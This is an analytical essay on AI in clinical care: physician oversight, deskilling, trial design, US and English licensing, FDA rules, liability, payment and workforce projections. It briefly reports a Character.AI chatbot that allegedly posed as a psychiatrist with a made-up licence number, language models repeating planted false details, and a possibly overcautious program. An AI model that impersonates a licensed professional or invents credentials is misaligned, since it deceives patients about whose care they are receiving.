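Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have known that these patients were unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. Laboratory tests showed that the model's help did not significantly improve the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. This result supports the on-site physicians in general, but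 it can't show who was right about blood pressure. Either way, a study that relies on people reading notes may find a benefit that patients don't receive, and many of the studies in which AI beat doctors have this limitation.

The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The model's comments improved when it received the symptoms the physician had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. A better model might have helped more.

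Neither African study tested physicians using or checking the AI. A fully trained doctor should be better at telling good advice from bad, but for the same reason should have less to gain from the advice.

### Losing the skill to check

Checking also depends on a skill that doctors may lose by relying on AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

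In the earlier example, the doctor improved on the AI's accuracy despite overturning 3% of its correct answers. If that doctor's skill declined and they corrected only 25% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, they would fix 25 wrong answers per 1,000 patients but overturn 27 correct ones. A check that helps when a hospital introduces the program could therefore become slightly harmful a few years later, even if the rules stay the same.

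Students who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. In a Chinese study that Bihorac describes, medical students practised on cases with different kinds of help. A week later, they tried to diagnose a difficult case without help. Of those who had used an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% got the diagnosis right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask the AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked alone. So AI can also help students learn, and working alone was no better than being able to ask for answers. But the study tested them on only one case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the students.

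Not every lost skill matters. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they rarely need to. Emanuel himself wants hospitals to keep some doctors who can work without AI, in case a power failure or cyberattack shuts down the computers.

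Doctors' ability to improve on AI might change over time, as chess players' did. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005. For some years, a person and a computer playing together could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the computer alone was better than the best such teams. If diagnosis goes the same way, doctors will improve on AI's diagnoses for only a limited period after AI becomes better than they are.

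A chess program always sees the whole board correctly, but a medical program may not detect that its information is wrong. A reader commenting on Prasad's essay argues that written cases hide this problem because someone has already checked the facts. The doctor can then correct only the reasoning, which is where the AI is strongest. The reader cites a 2025 experiment in which language models repeated or elaborated on a single planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. In a clinic, the doctor might notice that a patient who supposedly had an appendix removed has no scar.

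### Whether patients can supply the facts themselves

Robert Wachter, another physician, agrees with much of the essay, including that AI will often outperform doctors if it receives carefully selected facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts, and cites an Oxford study in which chatbots did much worse with members of the public than with written cases. He also compares the doctor to a hotel doorman. An automatic door can take over opening the door, but not the doorman's other tasks, such as watching who comes in.

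In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a post published by Wachter (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that participants in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms. One changed "the worst headache" to a "bad headache", which a patient with that headache might not have done. They also cite AMIE's interviews with actors and the Cedars-Sinai visits as evidence that AI can gather the facts itself. This is a good answer to the Oxford study, but actors have a script to draw on, and the Cedars-Sinai patients had simple complaints. When AMIE interviewed real patients, its first diagnosis was right for 56% of them.

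They answer the doorman comparison by saying that doormen don't kill people. They cite an estimate that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and compare a doctor assisted by AI to a driver with automatic braking, who is still more dangerous than a self-driving car. This comparison assumes that the medical AI is already as safe as the car, which has the advantage of its own cameras. But they are right that whatever a doctor adds through conversation or reassurance has to outweigh any harm from overruling correct answers. A clinic could keep the conversation without giving the doctor a veto over every decision.

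### What trial would decide the matter

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the hospital physician Sumant Ranji makes a different objection, that most of the studies in which AI beats doctors measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. Hospitals spent decades measuring whether doctors followed recommended steps, and learned that doing better on these doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which notes and plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. He wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm.

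Such a trial would need three groups of similar patients to test the essay's claim directly. Doctors would treat the first group without AI. In the second, AI would make the recommendations and a doctor would check each one. In the third, AI would act alone and escalate patients when its confidence was low. Neither African study compared the second and third groups, which is the most important comparison.

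The trial would have to be large, because treatment failure was rare in Kenya. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each of three groups, or more than 32,000 in all. The true number would be higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

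High blood pressure would be a more practical place to start. If half of patients normally reach their target, about 1,600 in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 55%. Blood pressure is only an indirect measure of whether care prevents strokes, but its link to strokes is much better established than the link between good notes and patients' health.

Researchers could also measure c and f in the same trial. Doctors could write down what they would have changed in the AI-only group, but step in only if a patient was in danger. The patients' later results would show which of those changes would have helped. Someone would first have to permit the AI to treat patients alone and accept responsibility for what it did. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment tends to prevent such studies.

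## Licences, liability and payment

Even a program that did well in such a trial would need permission to treat patients, someone to answer for its mistakes and someone to pay for its work. In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine, the FDA regulates medical devices, courts decide who compensates an injured patient, and insurers decide which services to pay for. These institutions developed around human doctors, and any of them can keep a task with doctors even after a machine can do it.

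### Who may practise medicine

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. A licence normally goes to a person who has passed examinations and whom a board can discipline. A Delaware law of April 2026 bars any "nonhuman entity" from being licensed as a physician, physician assistant or nurse, and from using those titles, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

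A state can also relax its own rules. For its renewal pilot, Utah made exceptions to its laws on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and remote prescribing, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out to ASCO AI in Oncology that such exemptions can't waive federal law. They don't apply in other states either, and a licensing agency's promise not to act doesn't stop an injured patient from suing.

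Federal law requires a prescription to come from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Supplying a prescription drug without a valid prescription is a form of "misbranding", which can bring civil or criminal penalties. Gerke and her co-authors ask whether this rule covers prescribing by AI, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Utah requires a licensed doctor's name on every prescription, but a court might doubt that a doctor who never saw the request had prescribed the drug.

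The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a bill in Congress, would settle the question by counting an AI as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI. The bill would legalise AI prescribing but also require the federal review that Utah's pilots may have skipped. It has been in committee since January 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

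Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa proposed bills to license medical AI. The bills would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice and several levels of licence, depending on what the AI does and how independently. A company could have started with a provisional two-year licence under state supervision. Both legislatures finished their 2026 sessions without passing the bills, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

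States have been strictest about psychotherapy. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, mostly by using their power to license therapists (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). In Colorado and Maine, a licensed therapist may use AI for paperwork and other support but may not let it conduct therapy. These laws block AI from work it could otherwise take on early, because therapy is almost entirely conversation and so is one of the easiest clinical tasks for a language model to attempt.

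Texas is more permissive about diagnosis. Licensed practitioners there may use AI to diagnose and plan treatment if they review its output and make the final decision, according to Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*.

Some laws also create work for clinicians. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 six states required a physician or another qualified professional to review a health insurance claim before the insurer could reject it. Georgia's version, which takes effect in January 2027, permits the use of AI in coverage decisions but requires a licensed professional to approve every refusal. Legislators could divide clinical tasks the same way. For example, they might let a program send a patient to hospital but require a doctor's agreement to send one home.

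Licensing law can also apply to companies that have not sought to practise medicine. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. One of its chatbots allegedly called itself a psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state is seeking a court order to stop this and does not have to show that anyone was harmed. No court had ruled on the case by the summer.

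### When software needs the FDA's permission

Federal law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device. To qualify, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces or continuous glucose readings.

2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, individual test results and guidelines.

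3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.

4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

A program that uses a patient's symptoms and blood results to suggest possible diagnoses to a doctor can be exempt from review as a medical device. If it gives the same list to the patient, it counts as a device. The exemption also depends on urgency. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack for a doctor may be exempt, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is not, because the doctor may not have time to check its reasoning.

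These rules give developers a reason to keep a doctor involved, since doing so can exempt their program from federal review. The exemption relies on the doctor to catch the program's mistakes, and studies of doctors working with AI give only mixed evidence that they do.

Doctronic's renewal program deals directly with patients. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that the program meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and the company reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In an interview reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July 2026, Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

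Gerke raises the same questions about Nolla Health's acne program: whether it is a device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether it got permission. On a plain reading of the four criteria, it looks like a device for two reasons: it analyses photographs for a medical purpose, and once it prescribes alone, no professional checks its decisions before they reach the patient. The FDA could still choose not to enforce its rules, but that would protect the company only as long as the agency kept to that choice.

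The company UpDoc has taken the federal route, announcing in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its program. The program talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their clinician. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the dose. This design is much easier to test than one in which the model chooses doses freely.

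The FDA has also asked for comments on a new way to assess generative AI, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The approach is not yet policy. A program would first take a broad set of tests, then show that it works in more realistic conditions. The requirements would rise with the program's independence and with the harm a wrong answer could do. In the agency's examples, a program that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling users to talk to their doctor would not make a directive answer count as less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

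### One bleeding ulcer, two lawsuits

Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical board, worries about patients on blood thinners who develop a stomach ulcer. If a program renews the prescription without asking about signs of bleeding, and the patient is hospitalised with a severe bleed, Smith's options depend on whether a doctor approved the renewal.

| Whom he could sue | A doctor approved the renewal | The program renewed the drug alone |
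|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Malpractice, for approving it without asking about bleeding | Harder, unless the doctor was responsible for supervising the program and did it carelessly |
| The clinic or company running the service | Its employee's mistake, or its own careless choice of software | Careless use or monitoring of the program |
| The developer | A defective product or careless design, but the developer can blame the doctor | A defective product or careless design, with no reviewing doctor to blame |

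In a malpractice case, the patient has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonable doctor would have and that this caused the injury. A claim against the software's developer is less certain, partly because courts have not always treated software as a product. The developer can also argue that the real cause of the harm was the doctor's failure to catch the error.

California's Assembly Bill 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from using that argument as a defence, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Both houses passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026)). An earlier California law still prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to LegiList's *AB 2575*, but a company may be able to blame the doctor who trusted its AI.

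Doctors can face a claim whether they follow an AI's advice or overrule it. BMJ Future Health (2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid cyst to be harmless when an AI program has classified it as probable cancer. If she follows the program, the patient may get unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrules it and the patient does have cancer, she may be liable for delaying treatment.

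When the program acts alone, a court would have to decide whether to compare it with a reasonable doctor, another program, or a better-designed version of itself. The bleeding patient might have a fairly easy case, because a question about bleeding would have been easy to add and the transcript would show that it was never asked. Doctors usually leave a much less complete record of their reasoning.

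State legislators disagree about who should be responsible. A Missouri bill would make excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice, while a Louisiana bill that died would have made chatbot companies pay for injuries even if they had taken reasonable care. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none of which had become law by the summer.

Doctronic tried to disclaim liability in its terms of service, while the maker of the retinal program IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for the program's diagnoses. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a lawyers' commentary on JD Supra, suggests that the insurance in Utah's pilot may influence how regulators and courts later assign responsibility.

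Insurers have little data for pricing this risk, because autonomous treatment has produced almost no claims. If compensation for one severe bleed came to $500,000, it would take all of Doctronic's income from 125,000 renewals at $4 each. The company could probably insure renewals of acne creams or thyroid tablets cheaply, but the cost of covering blood thinners might keep them off the program's list even if the state allowed them.

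### Who gets paid when no doctor works

Health insurers mostly have no category for care without a clinician, as epocrates notes in its summary of the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI. Medicare, for instance, sets the price of a doctor's service by adding up the physician's work, the cost of running the practice and malpractice insurance. The physician's work makes up about half of the total on average, and it would be zero for an autonomous program.

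As of January 2026, Medicare's physician fee schedule had 26 codes for clinical AI, but only three were permanent, according to Manatt Health. The rest are temporary and mainly track how often clinics use the software. There is a code for autonomous retinal readings, but it is little used. Colorado has prohibited public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy by an AI.

Paying clinics for each visit also discourages them from automating visits. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure has four 15-minute visits a year, a doctor's time costs the clinic $3 a minute, and a program could do the same work for $20 a year. If the insurer pays $100 for each visit and nothing for the program, the clinic makes $220 a year with the doctor but would lose $20 a year with the program. If the insurer pays a fixed yearly amount however the clinic does the work, switching to the program saves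 the clinic $160 a year.

| How the insurer pays | Left after four visits | Left if the program does the work |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per visit | $220 | $20 loss |
| $360 per year | $180 | $340 |
| $180 per year | Nothing | $160 |

ACCESS is a ten-year Medicare experiment that began in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations. It pays them between $180 and $360 a year for each patient with certain long-term conditions, much less than similar services charge now. Manatt Health expects participants to depend heavily on AI and automation, since the payments would not cover much of a doctor's time.

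A fixed payment also rewards a clinic for doing too little. ACCESS ties its payments to patients' results to prevent this. But a clinic has less reason to address problems that the experiment doesn't measure, such as an overdue cancer screening.

### The same questions in England

British law protects doctors' title and limits particular acts, including prescribing, to registered professionals, but it does not reserve the whole practice of medicine to doctors. Nurses and pharmacists with extra training can also prescribe. These rules are national, so a region can't waive them as Utah waived its own. So what AI may do varies by task. Hospitals can let the skin cancer program DERM discharge patients on its own, but a person has to sign an X-ray report.

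A patient harmed in an NHS hospital normally claims against the hospital trust, and a state scheme pays the compensation. Since 2019 a similar scheme has covered family doctors in England. Doctors still answer to their regulator, but an institution already bears most of the financial risk.

The English payment system also favours automation more than the American one. Hospital doctors earn salaries, and family practices receive much of their income as a yearly sum for each registered patient. A practice therefore keeps the saving if someone cheaper does the work, and many have given routine diabetes and asthma checks to nurses. Yet clinicians in England still make most of the decisions that American doctors make. Changing American payment and liability rules would probably not move many tasks to AI unless the other rules also changed and the evidence improved.

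### Whether a person has to answer for the decision

Doctors' organisations defend many of these rules by arguing that a person should be accountable for a patient's care. In its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, the American Medical Association (AMA) lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA says its aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it accepts that some work could move to other staff, to patients or to technology.

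Only the first two responsibilities are mainly about the care of an individual patient. The others give physicians a leading part in deciding how medicine changes, including which tasks they keep, but the framework includes no test for making that decision. According to the framework, patients rely on physicians for accountability "that technology alone cannot" provide, but there is no explanation of why a company that owns the technology couldn't provide it.

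In a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026), quoted at length by UVA Research News, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written records. They argue that choosing what to do next is different because it often has no single correct answer. For example, an 80-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who keeps falling may have to choose between a higher risk of stroke and a higher risk of bleeding. A good doctor will sometimes depart from the guideline for such a patient, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

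They add that having to answer for a decision changes how a person makes it. A clinician who will be held accountable weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly.

This is a good argument for keeping a doctor in decisions that depend on a patient's own priorities. It is much weaker for a retinal photograph, where the question is whether the eye is damaged. Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the result. By that standard, a doctor who approves a long queue of renewals without thinking about them isn't accountable for them, even if the doctor is legally responsible. Their argument therefore counts against requiring a signature on everything.

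Having a stake can also distort a doctor's judgement. The specialist with the thyroid patient may order a biopsy mainly to protect herself, even though she is fairly sure the lump is harmless. A program has no such motive, but its developer might make it overcautious for the same reason.

A company can take over some of what people want from accountability. It can pay compensation, probably more reliably than an individual doctor if it has enough insurance, and it can correct an error for every future patient at once. Hospital laboratories already work in a similar way. They send out thousands of results that no doctor has checked individually, and each laboratory is accountable for its methods as a whole. But a company can also disclaim liability in its terms of service or go out of business before a claim reaches it. It also can't explain to a family why it took a risk with their father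 unless it employs someone who understood the decision.

The other reply is that doctors have an interest in keeping their tasks. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template many of the state licensing bills follow, says opposition to medical AI comes mainly from fears about income and jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The AMA did adopt a policy in June 2026 of seeking regulations that require AI to be part of physician-led processes, according to Physicians Practice (2026). The California Nurses Association likewise co-sponsored Assembly Bill 2575, which would have prohibited AI from replacing professional judgement and made it harder for developers to blame staff.

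Meier's side has interests too, since a co-founder of the software company Palantir founded the institute. Whether the doctors are right doesn't depend on either side's motives, and Utah's own AI office came to share much of the state medical board's concern about renewals without a full medical record.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners treat patients without a physician's supervision. Nurse practitioners are licensed, can explain their decisions, and can be sued or lose their licences, so a lack of accountability can't be the reason for that campaign. The AMA's main argument is that nurse practitioners have less training than physicians. This is a claim about the quality of care, which studies can test for both nurses and AI.

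## How many doctors are needed and who does the remaining work

Even if the law and insurers let AI take over many of a doctor's tasks, the number of doctors need not fall. That number depends on how much more care people use once each visit takes less of a doctor's time, and on who provides that care.

### The arithmetic of doctor hours

The calculation starts from an identity:

doctor hours = visits × doctor hours per visit

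If AI cut the hours per visit by 30%, the same number of visits would take 70% of the hours. Visits would then have to rise by 43% to bring total hours back to their original level (1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43). The 30% is hypothetical and far more than doctors have saved so far. In the largest study of AI scribes, clinicians saved 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or about 3%, which a rise in visits of about 3% would offset.

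Visits might rise because care becomes cheaper. The *price elasticity of demand* is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If AI cut the doctor's time per visit by 30%, that time were the only cost of a visit, and the clinic passed on the whole saving, the price would also fall by 30%, and an elasticity of 1 would keep total doctor hours unchanged. But the physician's work makes up only about half of what Medicare pays for a service. The price would then fall by about 15%, and keeping doctor hours unchanged would require an elasticity of about 2.2.

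| Elasticity of demand | Change in doctor hours if the price falls 30% | Change in doctor hours if the price falls 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −25% | −28% |
| 0.5 | −16% | −24% |
| 1 | None | −18% |
| 2.2 | +53% | None |

If AI reduced the work doctors do, the same number of doctors could each work fewer hours. American physicians report working 57.8 hours a week, so a 30% cut would bring them down to about 40, a normal working week. Somebody would have to be willing to pay them the same for fewer hours.

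### How much more care people use when it is cheaper

The best evidence on how price affects the use of care is still the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982. It randomly assigned about 2,000 American families to insurance plans that charged them between nothing and 95% of the cost of their care, up to a yearly limit. Manning and colleagues (1987) reported that people with free care saw a doctor 4.55 times a year, compared with 2.73 times for those on the 95% plan. Economists usually summarise the results as a price elasticity of about 0.2.

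Free care raised visits by 67%, more than the 43% increase that doctors would need. But that increase required cutting the patient's price from nearly the full cost to zero, and most insured patients already pay only a small part of the bill. A patient who pays 20% of a $100 visit would save $3 if the price fell by 15%, and few people would see a doctor more often to save that amount.

Newer estimates vary. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues (2017) studied a large employer that moved its staff from free care to a high-deductible plan, and found that spending fell by 12 to 14%. In Oregon, where a 2008 lottery gave some low-income adults the chance of public insurance, those who gained it were about 35% more likely to see a doctor outside hospital. Kowalski (2016) found much higher elasticities than RAND, between 0.76 and 1.49 depending on how much people spent, though even the highest is well below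 2.2.

Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine, is more optimistic about demand. The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor* summarises his 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which compares medicine to coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because engines became worth using in more places. This is now called the Jevons paradox. Khullar points out that surgeons did more cataract operations and joint replacements once these became safer and took less of a doctor's time.

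The paradox requires a price elasticity of demand above 1, which most studies of medical care don't find. Khullar's surgical examples are probably exceptions because the operations also improved, which attracted patients who would once have refused the risk. AI could have a similar effect if it made visits better as well as shorter. The price studies can't rule this out because they measured demand for the care available at the time.

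Nitzan Anav, the doctor who wrote the summary, imagines a program that continuously reviews every patient's record and suggests the next preventive step. That would greatly increase the amount of medical care. But it would increase the hours of work for doctors only if enough of the suggestions led to doctor visits, and a program that can spot an overdue blood test may also be able to order it.

### Waiting lists and unmet need

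When patients pay little, the wait for an appointment often limits their use of care more than the price does. A 2025 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare found that new patients in 15 large American cities waited an average of 31 days. Making care more convenient can bring in many patients. Ashwood and colleagues (2017) estimated that 88% of video and telephone consultations for respiratory infections were new use of care, and only 12% replaced another visit.

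A long waiting list can be a temporary backlog, even when doctors already see as many patients as request appointments. For example, a clinic that receives 100 requests a week, sees 100 patients a week and has 400 people waiting would have a constant four-week wait. If AI let the same doctors see 143 patients a week, they would clear the list in a little over nine weeks. They would then have 43 empty appointments a week, unless the shorter wait attracted more patients. Martin and Smith (1999) estimated that in England a 10% shorter wait for non-urgent surgery raised demand by only about 2%.

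People who never join a list are a larger source of extra demand. *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024), a report for the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimated how many doctors the United States would have needed in 2021 if everyone had used care like insured white people in the suburbs, after allowing for differences in age and illness. It would have needed 202,800 more than the 854,000 it had, an increase of 24%. Removing only the differences due to insurance and location gave an increase of 14%. So even if AI removed every barrier to care, use would not rise by the 43% in the example, and an ageing population would have to account for the rest. The report projects that the number of Americans aged 65 and over will grow by 34% between 2021 and 2036.

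Much of the unmet need is also far from the doctors who might have time to spare. According to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty*, federal projections for 2038 put the supply of doctors at 95% of need in metropolitan areas and 42% elsewhere. An hour that AI saves a doctor in Boston helps a patient in rural Mississippi only if the doctor can treat her by video and holds a licence valid there.

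### What the shortage projections assume

These forecasts come from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency. Its latest, *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), projects a shortage of 141,160 full-time doctors in 2038. Half of that shortage, 70,610 doctors, is in primary care, according to HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce 2025* (2025).

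Projections of the doctor shortage have changed substantially in a short time. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2022) projected a shortage of 81,180 in 2035, and HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected 187,130 in 2037. The AAMC projects a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 in 2036. AAMC's *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing* acknowledges that earlier national projections "have not been precisely accurate". In 1980 a federal advisory committee wrongly predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000.

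None of HRSA's figures allows for AI. As HRSA (2025) explains, the agency divides the care that Americans were expected to use in 2023 by the number of full-time doctors, then applies the same ratio to the larger and older population of 2038. Under this method, a doctor in 2038 handles as many visits as a doctor in 2023. HRSA's *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* lets users change retirement ages, the number of graduates and patients' access to care, but has no setting for productivity. HRSA's *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025) lists AI among the trends that could make the agency's forecasts wrong. It also says that the model does not account for shortages raising wages, which would normally bring in more workers and reduce demand.

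AI's effect can be roughly factored into projections of how many doctors are needed. Today's Hospitalist reports that HRSA expects the US to have 88% of the doctors it needs in 2038, which implies a need for about 1.18 million and a supply of about 1.04 million.

| Doctor time saved per visit | Extra care that people use | Result in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 140,000 doctors short |
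| 12% | None | Balanced |
| 30% | None | About 210,000 doctors too many |
| 30% | 24% | Roughly balanced |
| 30% | 43% | About 140,000 doctors short |

A 12% saving, four times what scribes have achieved, would remove the projected shortage. The table treats all doctors as interchangeable, so it is much too simple for surgeons, whose work AI is likely to speed up least. But it shows that a saving of more than 12% would put doctors' jobs at risk unless people also used more care.

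England's government, by contrast, is counting on AI. The 2023 workforce plan aimed to double medical school places by 2031/32, but the present government has distanced itself from such targets, according to the Health Foundation, a research charity. Pulse reports that under the government's ten-year health plan, the NHS would have fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected. Dean (2026) reports in *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests* that under a leaked draft of the new workforce plan, the NHS would rely more on AI and recruit fewer people overall, but might need up to 49,000 more family doctors by 2035.

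The King's Fund, a health think tank, wants the government to show that its productivity assumptions rest on evidence. The RCN, the main nurses' union, reports that health workers' organisations have asked the government to pause the plan for much the same reason. The chancellor announced a review of NHS productivity and AI only in October 2026, five months after the leak (Pye (2026), in *Budget 2026*). The plan is now expected in the new year, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026). If the savings don't appear, England will have trained too few people, and correcting that will take about a decade.

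### Nurse practitioners with a good program

Some of the work that remains after automation may go to people who are not physicians, most obviously nurse practitioners, because there are already many of them and they train faster than physicians. Their number grew by 38.5% between 2020 and 2024, to about 307,000, while enrolment in American medical schools rose by about 6% over four years (HRSA). Medicare pays 85% of the physician's rate for a nurse practitioner's work, so a clinic that pays a nurse practitioner about half a physician's salary keeps much of the difference.

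Trials in ordinary primary care suggest that patients do about as well with nurses as with physicians. Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or physicians and found no significant difference in their health after six months. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomised trials concluded that care by nurses probably gives similar or better results, though the visits take longer and the effect on cost is uncertain.

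Chan and Chen (2022), however, found that nurse practitioners did worse on average than physicians in emergency departments for American veterans. The number of nurse practitioners on duty there varies from day to day, so chance largely determines who treats a patient. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer and raised the cost of the visit by 7%, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospital admissions afterwards. The extra costs exceeded the saving on wages. The gap between nurse practitioners and physicians was wider for complicated patients. Yet individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time.

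Chan and Chen attribute the gap partly to training, and AI could supply some of the missing expertise. Junior clinicians tend to gain more from AI than senior ones. But the health workers in Nigeria barely improved with AI, according to ratings by on-site doctors. A nurse practitioner has much more training than those workers and would be using a better model, so the result may well be better, but no one has yet run a large trial to test this.

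Preliminary results from a workforce model that the AAMC built with the research organisation RAND suggest that moving tasks to other staff could greatly reduce the shortage of primary care doctors, with less effect in other specialties. *Modeling Physician Workforce Supply, Demand, and Need Using System Dynamics* (Tomoaia-Cotisel, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which treats clinical need separately from demand for care. The results are consistent with the trials, in which nurse practitioners did best at routine primary care. Half of HRSA's projected shortage is in primary care, so nurse practitioners with AI could fill much of the total, but hospitals could still be short of surgeons.

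Patients can also take over some of a doctor's work. McManus and colleagues (2014) had British patients at high risk of heart disease measure their blood pressure with a home monitor and use written instructions to adjust their tablets, following a plan agreed with their doctor. After a year, their systolic pressure was 9.2 points lower than that of patients in usual care. A program could extend the method to people who find such instructions confusing, which would shift work from doctors to patients without adding to other clinicians' work.

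### The last time the job split

Family doctors and internists used to look after their own patients in hospital. Since the 1990s, American hospitals have handed much of this work to hospitalists, a term Robert Wachter and Lee Goldman coined in 1996. HRSA estimates that between 36,600 and 39,900 doctors trained in primary care now work as hospitalists. This change divided the physician's job between two groups of physicians without automating any of it.

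Meltzer and Chung (2010) explain the split as a trade-off between the time one doctor loses switching between the two places and the coordination needed when two doctors share a patient. If the round trip to the hospital takes 40 minutes, a doctor with eight patients there spends five minutes of travel on each, while a doctor with only one spends 40. As doctors had fewer patients in hospital at any time, telephoning a colleague who was there all day became more efficient than making the trip.

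Splitting care between hospitalists and patients' own doctors still had a coordination cost. Kuo and Goodwin (2011) compared older Medicare patients treated by hospitalists with similar patients treated by their own doctors. The hospitalists' patients went home about 0.6 days sooner, and their hospital charges were $282 lower. But Medicare spent $332 more on them in the month after they left, partly because more of them returned to the hospital. The hospital kept the saving and Medicare paid the cost of splitting care, so the arrangement spread even though it may not have saved money overall. AI could divide the work in the same way, with a clinic benefiting from a program while another provider's emergency department treats the patients harmed by its mistakes.

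Meltzer later set up a programme in Chicago that reunites hospital and clinic care under one doctor for patients who are often hospitalised. These patients are in hospital often enough to justify the doctor's trips there, and the doctor already knows the history that a hospitalist would have to reconstruct.

### Pay, hiring and junior doctors

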